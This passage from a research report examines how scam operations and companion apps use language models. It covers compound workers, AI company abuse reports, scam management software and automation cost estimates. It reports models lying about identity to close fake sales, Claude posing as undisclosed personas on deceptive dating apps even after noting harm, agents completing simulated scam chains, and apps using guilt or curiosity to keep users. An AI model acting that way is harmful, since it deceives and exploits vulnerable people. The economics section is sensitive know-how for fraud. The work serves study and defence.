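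*I Do Intend to Deliver*, from November 2026, is the most recent of these. Each of ten current models played both the buyer and a seller who offers free garden furniture but asks for a delivery fee in advance. The buyer paid in 61% of 1,200 conversations, usually by about the third message. When the seller went along with the scam, three kinds of buyer, from credulous to cautious, paid in about 90% of conversations, while guarded buyers, who wanted to know who they were dealing with, paid in 21%. Kimi K3 persuaded guarded buyers by inventing a phone number in 16 conversations, and they paid every time.

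The experiment had more or less built in that last result, which looks like trust turning into compliance. The guarded buyer's instructions said that a phone number or a full name would be enough to change its mind. The study does show that many current models will lie about who they are to close a sale. It can't show how often a wary person would accept the lie, because the simulated buyer was told what would convince it. Simulating weeks of courtship would raise the same problem, since the victim's instructions would have to specify how lonely it is and how long it takes to fall for someone.

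## What scam operations do with language models

What we know about how scam gangs use AI comes from people who have left their compounds, accounts that AI companies have banned, and files and software that investigators have examined. These sources all show that gangs use language models every day. In most cases, though, a person still runs the conversation, and the record of the victim is kept outside the model.

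### What the workers reported

Gressel and colleagues interviewed their 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 had done low-level work, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers began asking about AI only in late 2024, so their evidence on it comes from 34 interviews. All 34 people said their operation used ChatGPT every day. Managers gave strict orders to avoid Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government.

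Workers trained for weeks and then followed a standard copy-and-paste routine. They asked ChatGPT to polish rough drafts in the style of, for example, an "upper-class professional", and to translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian. They also pasted in a victim's latest messages, or the whole conversation, and asked for a reply that took the history into account.

In that last use, the worker's chat log serves as the memory. ChatGPT's own memory feature would probably hinder more than help, because a worker may use one account for dozens of victims, and the feature would store facts about all of them together.

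For less common practices, Gressel and colleagues give ranges instead of counts. They call a practice routine if at least 26 of the 34 people reported it (75% or more) and emerging if 11 or fewer did (under 35%). Brief video calls with a swapped face were routine. Three uses of language models were emerging. Some gangs had models write many variations of the "wrong number" greeting. Some managers collected prompts that had worked well and gave them to staff, which is a simple version of the operator loop. In a few trials, one worker used a model to answer several victims at once.

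Nobody reported a fully automated Line. In the Myanmar operation that the researchers mapped, about 260 people, or 87% of the staff, worked on the Hook and the Line. ChatGPT had made their work faster, but the operation still needed them. Over the last year of interviews, though, the researchers saw more automation of the Hook and the early part of the Line.

Senior staff still handled the Sinker, even though the technology for it is cheap. One survivor had heard from a team leader that a copy of a fake trading website cost a little over $200. The hard part is dealing with a victim who hesitates. Staff have to improvise and judge the victim's mood while others fake the transactions and launder the money.

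The 34 people aren't a random sample. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and several may have worked in the same compound. Trafficked workers also see little of the operation beyond their own jobs, although the AI specialists should have known if their gang had an agent running whole relationships. A bigger limitation is that the interviews ended in 2025. Nobody interviewed had seen a fully automated Line, but models have since become much better and cheaper, so this is weak evidence about gangs at the end of 2026.

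Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) supports the main finding with the account of Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who says kidnappers seized him at Bangkok airport and took him to KK Park, a compound in Myanmar. He worked there with hundreds of other forced labourers, many of whom used the free version of ChatGPT to write messages to Americans. A free chatbot is enough for this work because the worker finds the victim, keeps the log and sends the replies.

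### From translation to a file on each victim

AI companies can see the text that scam workers copy into and out of their models. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (February 2025) describes a group of accounts that seemed to operate from Cambodia. Their users wrote comments under social media posts by men over 40, often doctors or others in medical jobs. The posts were often about golf, and some were years old. More often, the users had ChatGPT translate short chat messages between Chinese and either Japanese or English.

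Sometimes scammers asked the model to reply as a flirtatious young woman and pasted in her invented biography, with her name, education, job, hobbies and interest in online investment. OpenAI describes no similar profile of the victim, whose history presumably stayed in the messaging app, where the scammer could scroll back through it. Many of these attempts failed, and some targets said it was a scam or told the scammer to leave them alone.

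By August 2025, scammers could get this kind of help from a ready-made service. Anthropic (2025) reported on a Telegram bot that offered several AI models for romance scams. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, and its advertising described Anthropic's model, Claude, as the "high EQ model", meaning good with emotions. It could improve profile pictures and write replies for different stages of a scam, such as compliments for a potential victim. Anthropic mentions no store of information about victims, so each scammer probably kept their own. We can infer little about the number of victims from the number of users, since some people may have tried the bot once out of curiosity.

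In its October 2025 report, OpenAI described the same routine as the insiders had. One network, probably in Cambodia, had ChatGPT write biographies for fake investment experts. Its operators then pasted in messages from their targets and asked the model to continue the conversation in character. In Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*, Jack Stubbs, OpenAI's lead scams investigator, says that scammers most often misuse the models for basic translation of victims' messages, and then for help with the next reply.

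Another network in the October report sent bulk text messages inviting people to join WhatsApp groups, where about six accounts chatted about investing. One posed as an expert and the others as investors with different amounts of confidence. The gang controlled all of them and translated the entire conversation from Chinese in one go. Because everyone who joined could see the same conversation, the gang could build trust without knowing or remembering anything about a target until the "expert" suggested that they invest too.

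Date Bait, the network behind the fake dating agency in OpenAI's February 2026 report, kept much better records. Its adverts led to the chatbot receptionist, which asked each man what type of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram through a tracking link with a promotional code. There, automated replies and staff using ChatGPT kept him interested until a human mentor took over. The mentor set him a series of "missions", such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. Finally, the gang invented further fees, took what money it could and blocked him.

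OpenAI found that the gang used ChatGPT to produce daily reports on its victims. Each entry gave the victim's identity, how far the scam had got, which staff were assigned to the case and a "kill" value, the gang's estimate of how much it could demand in the final payment. The organisation, rather than one worker or the model, holds this persistent memory of each victim, so anyone on the team can pick up the case. The memory is very different from a companion app's. An entry for the bereaved woman might record only her savings and who was handling her, and not mention her mother.

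The gang's messages suggested that it was dealing with hundreds of targets at once and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either figure. The amounts in individual documents also need checking. In one letter, a victim was told to pay 20.5 million rupiah to fix a made-up data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at roughly 17,000 rupiah to the dollar, it was about $1,200.

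OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city. The network ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and impersonated police officers to demand fines. Its staff used ChatGPT to translate and write messages, including long romantic conversations, and to forge documents such as passports and legal notices. The network may have been in contact with hundreds of targets, but the only evidence for this is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT.

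The most detailed records that OpenAI describes from Poipet were about the workers. Users kept lists of staff debts, salary deductions, fines and loan repayments. They made social media adverts for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. The gang was still recruiting people to chat, so it had clearly not replaced them with agents. The scam victims' histories probably stayed in the chats.

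### Dating apps that ran themselves

The most automated operation in these reports was the China-based network of more than 20 dating apps mentioned earlier, rather than a scam compound. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the studio behind the network had used Claude to build the apps and to play most of the people on them. The studio advertised the apps as fully human. During two weeks in April, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented personas, who talked with at least 25,000 users.

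About three quarters of the profiles in a user's feed were AI personas and the rest were real people, with no way to tell them apart. Matching and messaging used up a limited allowance, and the user bought more with in-app coins. The personas ran without staff, moving each conversation through a fixed series of stages and deflecting requests for photos or video calls. They had instructions never to reveal that they were automated. Other parts of the system faked likes and profile visitors, and played recorded video when no real person was available.

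The real people were gig workers the studio recruited by invitation. They made live video calls and followed users on social media, which helped convince users that the apps were genuine. They hardly had to write anything, because a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. That choice overrode any reply Claude was producing at the same time. The studio paid the workers for each message, call and follow.

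A worker in a scam compound usually holds the conversation and asks a model for help with the wording, but on these apps the model held most of the conversations. The studio brought in a person when a user wanted to see a face.

The studio's own system held the memory. It tracked which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot, and it managed the stages through which Claude led them. Anthropic doesn't say what the studio did with its record of users' suspicions, but the obvious use would be to keep the deception going by sending doubtful users to a gig worker for a video call.

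Claude could see very little of this. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and the conversations showed neither the false advertising nor the charges for continuing to talk. Claude replied in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a small number of cases, including some where users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but still replied sympathetically as the persona.

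Most of these relationships were probably fairly shallow. Spread over at least 25,000 users, 2.36 million messages is at most about 94 per user over the fortnight, or fewer than seven a day, and anyone who matched with several personas divided those messages among them. In the CHATTERBOX study, real scammers typically took more than 70 messages to reveal any cryptocurrency details. A few users may have had long and intense relationships, but the typical user probably didn't get as far with any one persona as a victim gets in a romance-baiting scam.

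The studio didn't need them to, because its apps earned money from the conversation itself, whereas a romance-baiting gang spends weeks on conversation in the hope of one large theft. The studio therefore needed no Sinker, with its senior staff and fake trading platform. The case shows that a model can run something like the Line for thousands of people at once without human writers, but not that it can then persuade someone to hand over their savings. Anthropic gives no figures for how much users spent or how long they stayed, so we can't tell how profitable the deception was.

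Some political operations in the same Anthropic report kept much fuller files on people than any of the scams did. Anthropic linked one of them to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then impersonate him in live conversations with his contacts. They also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, and their agent had long-term memory files that carried instructions from one session to the next. In another case, an operator who was aligned with the Chinese government and spoke no Arabic used Claude over several days to approach potential informants in Syria. Anthropic suspects that a human case officer was to take over afterwards, much as a senior scammer takes over for the Sinker. A fraud gang could profile its victims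 in the same way as these political operations.

### Software for managing victims

Some compounds use software more advanced than a chatbot in a browser tab, but a worker still operates it. The Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), an investigation with the American television programme *Frontline*, describes how Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man, used such software after traffickers took him to a compound in Myanmar. He posed as Ella, a 28-year-old woman from Singapore, and had four days to make each victim fall in love with her. He said he usually kept up over 100 chats per shift, using dozens of profiles, while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons.

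Records that Koorimannil smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month, including a widowed tailor in Kurdistan, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a port officer in Argentina. He can't have built a relationship with more than a tiny fraction of them, though the Associated Press calls them victims. Even if he worked 16 hours every day, he would have had to contact a new person about every 35 seconds. The figure must mostly count first contacts, so it measures the Hook.

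The 100 conversations per shift are a better guide to the Line. Over 16 hours, he would have less than ten minutes for each person, which helps explain why a gang would want software to translate messages and suggest replies. His four-day deadline is also much shorter than the weeks that romance-baiting scams usually take, and shorter than the week the agent had in the trust experiment.

The Associated Press and C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates security threats, examined software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) sets out the technical findings. One product, KT Smart Translation, works inside 14 social media and messaging platforms and translates chats between more than 100 languages. It also records the chats, so a Chinese-speaking supervisor can read any of them in Chinese later. A new worker could presumably use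 the same record to take over a relationship.

KT also includes a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that stores background knowledge workers give it about a profession and uses it to suggest replies. This persistent memory is about the character rather than the victim, but it could let workers play more kinds of characters. One survivor told Gressel and colleagues that they had played a woman in the beauty industry partly because most men wouldn't ask for details. A worker with this chatbot could pose as an engineer and answer technical questions.

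The other set of tools came from a business called 007TG. Its SCRM Champion brings accounts on 15 platforms into one dashboard, where a bot using OpenAI's models writes automatic replies and suggests follow-up messages. SCRM probably stands for "social customer relationship management", and the software handles people much as a sales department handles potential customers. According to Di Girolamo, a worker can check whether a colleague has already contacted someone, and can share or export that person's details. The company also advertised automatic transfers of targets between users. With records shared across the network, a person who ignored one worker may hear from another who already knows something about them.

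SCRM Champion's advertising also promised to track shifts in the emotions that targets express. Di Girolamo thinks this could help managers judge how well each worker is doing. A gang could also use the data to learn which messages make people more affectionate or more anxious, and so speed up the operator loop. There is no evidence yet that a gang has done this.

Di Girolamo could inspect some of the tools' code, but encryption hid parts of SCRM Champion, including exactly which models it uses. Some of the feature descriptions come from marketing and from a 2024 advert for a freelance engineer, which show what the company wanted to build or sell rather than what workers did with it. Both businesses presented their products as tools for Chinese companies expanding abroad, and an honest online shop could use many of the same functions. 007TG closed in December 2025 and blamed hackers, so gangs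 may have moved to other software.

There is better evidence that customers of these businesses made money. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, calculated for the Associated Press that scammers who had bought the tools took in tens of millions of dollars. The estimate is based on payments recorded on public ledgers, not on what scammers say they earned. But it can't show how much the software contributed, because gangs that could afford it may already have been successful.

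### How much the reports miss

Each AI company sees only what people do with its own models, and scammers often use several. The Telegram bot offered a choice of models. The dating apps used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for suggested replies and pictures. 007TG's tool for monitoring workers could connect to more than 20 models and model providers, including American, French and Chinese ones, so a gang that lost access to one could switch to another.

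The companies don't catch everything on their own services either. Anthropic found the Telegram bot after a tip from an independent researcher, and OpenAI began its Poipet investigation after a tip from WhatsApp. OpenAI also banned three accounts based on information from the Associated Press. Software vendors and resellers make detection harder because a request may reach the AI company from their account, with no sign that it came from a scam compound. The dating app studio, for example, accessed models through resellers and changed accounts frequently.

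The published cases are also not representative. Companies choose which investigations to write up, and a network that used thousands of AI personas is more interesting than another group of people translating messages. The progression from translation in February 2025 to automated dating in 2026 may therefore exaggerate how much the typical gang has changed. The Poipet network, which OpenAI reported three months after the dating apps' busy two weeks in April, still looked much like the networks of 2025.

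The interviews and leaked records are valuable because they don't depend on what AI companies notice. The Associated Press spoke to 58 victims and about three dozen current and former scammers from 19 countries, and had tens of thousands of leaked files. Like Gressel and colleagues, its reporters found people running the scams using tools that included language models. But a gang that had replaced most of its workers with agents would leave fewer workers to interview, and if it ran an open model on its own computers, no AI company could observe it. The available methods are therefore least likely to find the most automated operations.

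### How far automation has gone

Automation has advanced by different amounts in different parts of the work.

| Work | Common arrangement in compounds | Most automated documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people | Workers send greetings in bulk, sometimes in variations that a model wrote | Adverts lead to a chatbot that greets and sorts the people who respond (Date Bait) |
| Keeping up the conversation | A worker pastes messages into a model and sends its reply | Personas chat with thousands of users without human writers (dating apps) |
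| Proving that the partner is real | A worker or stand-in makes a brief call with a swapped face | The app plays recorded video if no gig worker is free (dating apps) |
| Remembering the person | Chat logs, which staff read or paste into a model | The operator's system tracks suspicion and manages the stages of conversation (dating apps) |
| Taking the money | Senior staff press for large payments | Users buy credits in small amounts (dating apps) |

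Most documented gangs still rely on human workers who use language models. These workers no longer need to write as well or speak the victim's language as often, and each can handle more people. One worker can also take over another's relationship with a victim more easily, because a model can read a long chat log in seconds and reply in the same style.

The dating apps show that the conversation no longer needs a human writer, at least when the aim is to sell more conversation. No agent in these reports courts one victim for weeks, remembers what it learns and then takes the victim's savings without human help, but the components exist separately. Date Bait had a file on each victim with a price attached, and the dating apps held conversations unattended and recorded who was getting suspicious. Connecting the two would be a fairly ordinary software project, though a gang would still need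 people to handle the final payments and launder the money.

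## Whether automated long-term scams cost less than human labour

Scammers have little reason to build an agent that courts victims for weeks unless it costs less, or earns more, than the workers who do this now. Its cost also determines which people they can afford to target.

### Why scammers turn people away

A target is worth pursuing when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost:

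p × G > C

where p is the chance that the person eventually pays, G is what the gang then makes, and C is the cost of courting them. If G is $10,000 and C is $50, the gang breaks even when p is 0.5%, or one person in 200. If C falls to $5, it breaks even at 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

The $10,000 is only an illustration. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Romance scams surged again last year* (2026) puts the average Australian loss in 2025 at just over A$8,500, which is less than US$6,000. Gressel and colleagues report that losses in romance-baiting scams frequently reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

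Scammers don't know in advance who will pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats this as a classification problem, in which a false positive is someone the scammer pursues who never pays. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but talking to everyone who answers is expensive. Herley argues that an absurd story about Nigerian riches therefore helps the scammer by putting off people who would have become suspicious later. Screening matters most when potential victims are rare. In Herley's model, a tenfold fall in their density can reduce the number of victims the scammer finds a thousandfold.

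Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley's argument lacks data on which emails succeed, so the absurd ones might come from beginners who rarely make any money. Romance-baiting gangs, by contrast, open with a believable "wrong number" message that screens out few people, and do their screening in the next few conversations.

Suppose 100,000 people answer a gang's messages, and 100 of them would each pay $10,000 if someone courted them. Loose screening keeps 90% of those 100 and 20% of everyone else, while strict screening keeps 50% and 1%, respectively.

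| Screening | People courted | People who pay | Profit at $50 per person courted | Profit at $5 per person courted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100 | −$4,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Loose | 20,070 | 90 | −$103,500 | $799,650 |
| Strict | 1,049 | 50 | $447,550 | $494,755 |

At $50, only strict screening makes money. At $5, loose screening is the most profitable, so the gang courts 19 times as many people and robs 90 instead of 50. The additional victims seemed unpromising at first, perhaps because they answered slowly or expressed doubts.

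If the bereaved woman has only $2,000 in savings, a courtship that costs the gang $50 is worthwhile only if there is at least a 2.5% chance that she hands over all $2,000. If the courtship costs $5, a 0.25% chance is enough. Human workers also have limited time. A worker already talking to 100 people may drop her for someone richer, even if the gang expects to get more than $50 from her. A gang using an AI agent can rent more computers and pursue both.

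Cheap automated conversation would also weaken the decoys, or deliberate false positives, that some defenders use to waste scammers' time. Decoys could still collect scammers' payment details, but they would no longer tie up a human worker.

Some signs suggest that scammers are reaching different people, though nothing links this change to AI. SmarterArticles' *Romance Fraud Targets Gen Z* (2026) cites figures from Lloyds Banking Group, a British bank, for the year to August 2026. Reports of romance scams rose 24% overall and 59% among customers aged 18 to 24, who usually have less to steal. But people over 65 still accounted for 55% of the money lost, and young people may have become more willing to report scams. If gangs were mainly adding poorer victims, the average loss should fall, but in Australia it rose from about A$8,000 to more than A$8,500.

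### What a captive worker costs

The insiders who discussed AI with Gressel and colleagues in late 2024 and 2025 said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paid access to models. A compound has to house, feed and guard its workers and secure protection from local authorities, but it recovers some of the cost by charging workers inflated prices and keeping them in debt. One insider said workers were even charged for "breathing seaside air". Replacing workers with AI would also save less for a gang that has already built dormitories than for a new gang that could avoid building them.

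A rough calculation shows how the insiders could have been right. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the trafficked worker whose records reached the Associated Press, said he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift (Kinetz, 2026, *Four days to make victims fall in love*). If a worker like him costs the gang $50 a day, each conversation costs 50 cents a day, or $25 over 50 days. If the worker costs $10 a day, a 50-day conversation costs $5.

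Suppose an agent sends 20 messages a day for those 50 days, the victim sends as many back, and each message is 25 tokens long. By the end, the log contains 50,000 tokens. An agent that rereads the whole log before each reply processes about 25 million tokens. One that instead reads 5,000 tokens of summary and recent messages before each reply processes 5 million. The table leaves out the cost of writing the messages, which is small, and any discount for text the model has already processed.

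| What the agent reads before each reply | Cost at $2.50 per million tokens | Cost at $0.25 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The whole log | $62.50 | $6.25 |
| A summary and recent messages | $12.50 | $1.25 |

The higher price is what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o input text in late 2024. At that price, a $10-a-day worker was cheaper than either kind of agent, and a $50-a-day worker was cheaper than the agent that reread everything. At a tenth of the price, an agent that uses summaries is cheaper than either worker. The insiders' remark is therefore believable for its time, but it is weak evidence about costs at the end of 2026.

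### Agents in a simulated dating world

The best direct estimate comes from *Cheap Date?*, the simulation that Francis, Bright and Gallacher published on 3 December 2026. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) describes a simulated environment that linked a dating service, a social network and webmail. An agent had to work through them and then email the target a request for a bank transfer, with payment details. Human reviewers checked the software's judgments about which tasks the agent had completed.

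The researchers gave each of 19 models ten attempts. Agents reached the final email in 21 of the 190 runs, all of them with open models. Some smaller models couldn't complete the sequence, while the closed frontier models generally stopped earlier. The successful runs cost about $0.20 each on average, counting only model costs. EconoTimes also gives an average of about $0.30 per run. The researchers conclude that capable, mid-sized open models could reduce the cost of a scam by more than 90%.

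If that figure compares the same work by a model and a person, the person's labour must cost more than $2 to $3 per run. That would pay for roughly 40 minutes to an hour from a worker who costs $50 per 16-hour shift, or three to five hours from one who costs $10. But if the cheaper worker could finish the same work in half an hour, the labour would cost about 31 cents and the agent would save almost nothing. The saving therefore depends heavily on what the gang pays for captive labour and how quickly people work.

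The cost also depends on how often the agent fails. With ten attempts per model, the 21 successes must have come from at least three models, so the overall rate of 11% understates what the best models can do. A gang would choose one of those. If it still succeeded in only one run in five, each success would cost about $1.50 at 30 cents a run, saving at least half of a $3 labour bill. The researchers also used one common set-up and didn't tune the prompts or tools for each model. A gang that spent a few weeks doing so could probably get better results.

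### Victims who always say yes

The researchers programmed the simulated targets to comply. The simulation therefore tested whether an agent could carry out every step, but it did not measure the chance of success, p, which matters as much to a gang as the cost.

An agent that costs 90% less than a human scammer can still make a gang less money if people trust it less. If a target has a 1% chance of paying $10,000 to a human who costs $50, the gang expects a profit of $50. An agent that costs $5 makes the same expected profit with a 0.55% chance, so it only needs to be slightly more than half as persuasive. But if the target has a 10% chance of paying a human, the agent needs a 9.55% chance to match the human's expected profit of $950, because the $45 saving is small compared with the expected payment of $1,000.

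A gang might therefore use agents on the people its workers would otherwise ignore, and keep its best workers for the most promising victims. That would increase the number of victims without replacing many workers, at least at first. This division of work also fits the gangs' habit of having senior staff handle the Sinker.

Compliant targets also make the conversations shorter. According to EconoTimes, *Cheap Date?* leaves longer interactions, less compliant targets, account bans and mixed teams of people and agents for later tests. A longer courtship also takes more of a human worker's time, so agents could still cost less. But if an agent rereads its whole log, doubling the length of the relationship roughly quadruples the number of tokens it processes. To keep the cost from rising that fast, the gang would need summaries or retrieval, which bring lapses of memory.

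The very low costs reported in other experiments also come from short conversations. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, the marketplace study in which simulated buyers usually paid by about the third message, models cost the scammer about 2.5 cents per payment. In October 2024, *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* reported a cost of $0.12 for one type of phone scam. Its calls lasted minutes, and its agents completed 36% of their attempts overall. Short scams were therefore already cheap to automate when insiders were saying that models cost more than trafficked workers.

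### How fast the price is falling

The fall in AI prices since 2024 is probably the main reason the insiders and *Cheap Date?* disagree. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise the report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, and compare the fall to the price of a new car dropping from $50,000 to $296 in two years.

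Other measures show much smaller falls. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the posted price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026, while the price adjusted for quality fell by about half. The cost of completing a task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, used more tokens as each token got cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which also counts those extra tokens, found that a fixed level of performance still got much cheaper, even though running the best model became more expensive each year.

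Over two years, the trends lead to very different costs. This table shows what a courtship that cost $50 in model fees in late 2024 would cost if each trend had held since then.

| Measure | Cost two years later |
|---|---|
| Cheapest model that reaches a fixed benchmark score (Roodman) | $0.30 |
| Price adjusted for quality (Zhu) | $12 |
| Posted price of the same model (Zhu) | $41 |
| Cost per completed task (Zhu) | $50 |

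Roodman's measure is the closest to a scammer's situation because a gang doesn't need the best model. It can wait for a cheap model to become good enough and then switch, and a message asking how someone slept doesn't require long reasoning. But Roodman's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, and nobody has published a similar price series for keeping up a relationship. Prices for scammers could have fallen by much less than 13-fold a year and still have reversed the insiders' comparison, because a tenfold fall over the whole two years was enough in the earlier calculation.

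Open models also remove a non-price obstacle, the managers' fear of surveillance through Chinese models. A gang that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to send its conversations to the developer, even if the developer is Chinese.

### The costs that remain

As the model gets cheaper, other expenses make up more of the total cost. Scammers need accounts to contact people, and Gressel and colleagues report that gangs often set up profiles with identity documents that cost $70 to $100. An $85 identity adds $1.70 to the cost of each courtship if the platform bans the account after 50 courtships, and $17 if it bans the account after five. Even the lower figure is more than the $1.25 for the cheap agent with summaries. Gangs that find people through adverts also pay for the adverts, whether or not anyone responds.

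Some of these costs are also falling. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* describes phone farms, which let one operator control many phones and their accounts. Criminals can now rent cloud phones by subscription instead of buying the hardware, and use AI to write the scripts that run them. A copied trading website costs about $200, which is trivial when spread across many victims.

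The cost of video calls is harder to cut because many gangs still need a person to appear on them, either with a swapped face or as a stand-in. Automating the conversation doesn't make laundering cheaper. If launderers keep 30% of a $10,000 theft, the gang receives $7,000, so to break even, a $5 courtship needs a 0.07% chance of success instead of 0.05%.

Expenses other than labour limit how much automation can save. Suppose a courtship costs a gang $25 in labour and $10 in accounts, adverts and calls. An agent that does the talking for $1.25 cuts the labour bill by 95%, but the total falls by only 68%, from $35 to $11.25. A gang hoping for $10,000 would then break even on a target with a 0.11% chance of paying, compared with 0.35% before.

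## Whether companion apps use attachment for the user or against them

Like the studio behind the fraudulent dating apps, the operator of a companion app makes money from the relationship, so it usually earns more the longer the relationship lasts. The app can keep the user coming back by being good company or by making it unpleasant to leave.

### How companion apps make money

According to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), most companion apps rely on subscriptions, in-app purchases or adverts for income. These create slightly different incentives. If an app sells adverts or credits, every extra minute of conversation can bring in money. A subscriber pays the same however much they talk, and the operator pays for the computing behind each reply, so the most profitable subscriber talks a little and never cancels.

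Small changes in the cancellation rate can greatly affect how much an app earns from each subscriber. If an app charges $10 a month and 10% of its subscribers cancel each month, the average subscription lasts ten months and brings in $100. Cutting cancellations to 8% raises the average to 12.5 months and $125. These numbers are invented, but operators do face pressure to reduce cancellations. De Freitas and colleagues report that companion apps have sessions as long as those on gaming platforms but still lose many of their users in the long run.

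Attachment doesn't guarantee an income, though. Character.AI, where users talk to characters mostly created by other users, once handled 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume, according to figures cited in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Investors valued the company at more than a billion dollars in March 2023, when it had no revenue. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy and put itself up for sale, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The company blamed legal, regulatory and operational "headwinds". An operator that is short of money has an obvious reason to charge its devoted users more. A buyer may also get records of conversations people had while a different company ran the app.

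### One memory, two replies

Suppose the bereaved woman tells her companion app goodnight on a Sunday. The agent could reply that it knows Sundays have been hard since her mother died, and that it hopes she sleeps well. Or it could ask whether she really wants to be alone on a Sunday, of all nights. Both replies use the same stored fact and neither contains a false statement, but the second uses her grief to keep her talking.

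The second reply isn't always manipulative. If she had asked the agent to check on her on Sundays because she tends to lie awake, the question might be kind. The app's database alone would therefore reveal very little about whom the memory serves. The agent's behavior is more revealing when the user wants one thing and the operator gains from another, which probably happens most often when the user says goodbye.

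### Replies to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the app. De Freitas and colleagues searched conversation logs for 60 farewell expressions and found at least one in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, and in 23.2% of 2,650 on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. In the longest conversations the rate passed 50%. A goodbye is a clear signal that the user is about to leave, which gives the software a last chance to try to keep them.

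The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two researchers judged each reply.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried adverts |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
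| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics were to imply that the chatbot would be hurt, hint at something the user would miss, or describe physically holding the user back. The paper's headline rate of 37% excludes Flourish, and the rate across all six apps is 31%. Software sent the 1,200 farewells that the abstract calls "real", so no human user was trying to leave.

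De Freitas and colleagues expected Flourish to differ from the other apps, because it is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. Money plausibly explains that difference, but it doesn't explain the differences among the five commercial apps very well, since Chai carried adverts and had the lowest rate of the five. On several apps the researchers also talked to popular characters, so a possessive reply might have come from a character that someone wrote to be possessive. Or a model might have learned to reply that way from training on user feedback. In either case the operator could have stopped it, but the audit can't show that anybody at these companies designed it.

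To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes and then send it a goodbye. They chose the chatbot's reply at random. After a plain farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. After the other four tactics, they stayed for 42 to 63 seconds.

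The "up to 14×" increase in engagement reported in the abstract refers to the number of messages. Participants stayed at most 82 seconds longer, partly because anyone who wanted to know the "one more thing" had to wait for the reply. The reasons they gave for staying are more worrying, because curiosity and anger accounted for the extra engagement and enjoyment didn't. In 250 conversations that continued past the goodbye, three quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, and one reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

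A third experiment, with 1,160 people, varied whether the chat before the goodbye lasted 5 or 15 minutes. The curiosity tactic worked equally well after both, so it doesn't seem to need a relationship. Fifteen minutes is too short to test what a relationship would add, though, and De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that much longer or more intimate contact could strengthen tactics that rely on guilt. Guilt had no measurable effect in their experiments, perhaps because people rarely feel guilty about leaving a companion app they have just started using. The woman who has told an app about her mother for six months may feel guilty about leaving it.

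The fourth experiment tested whether these tactics could drive users away. Each of 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. A neutral reply scored 46, clinging replies scored 70, and a reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm scored 74. The curiosity tactic scored 43, no different from the neutral reply, although people recognised it as more manipulative.

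An operator that ran A/B tests on these replies would therefore drop the needy and threatening ones, which drive customers away, and keep the teasing one, which held people longest without putting them off. Market pressure might make companion apps less creepy but no more honest. But people's reactions to one exchange are a poor guide to how they would react to the hundredth tease, and an app that always had one more thing to say might eventually lose them too.

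### Loneliness over a month and over a year

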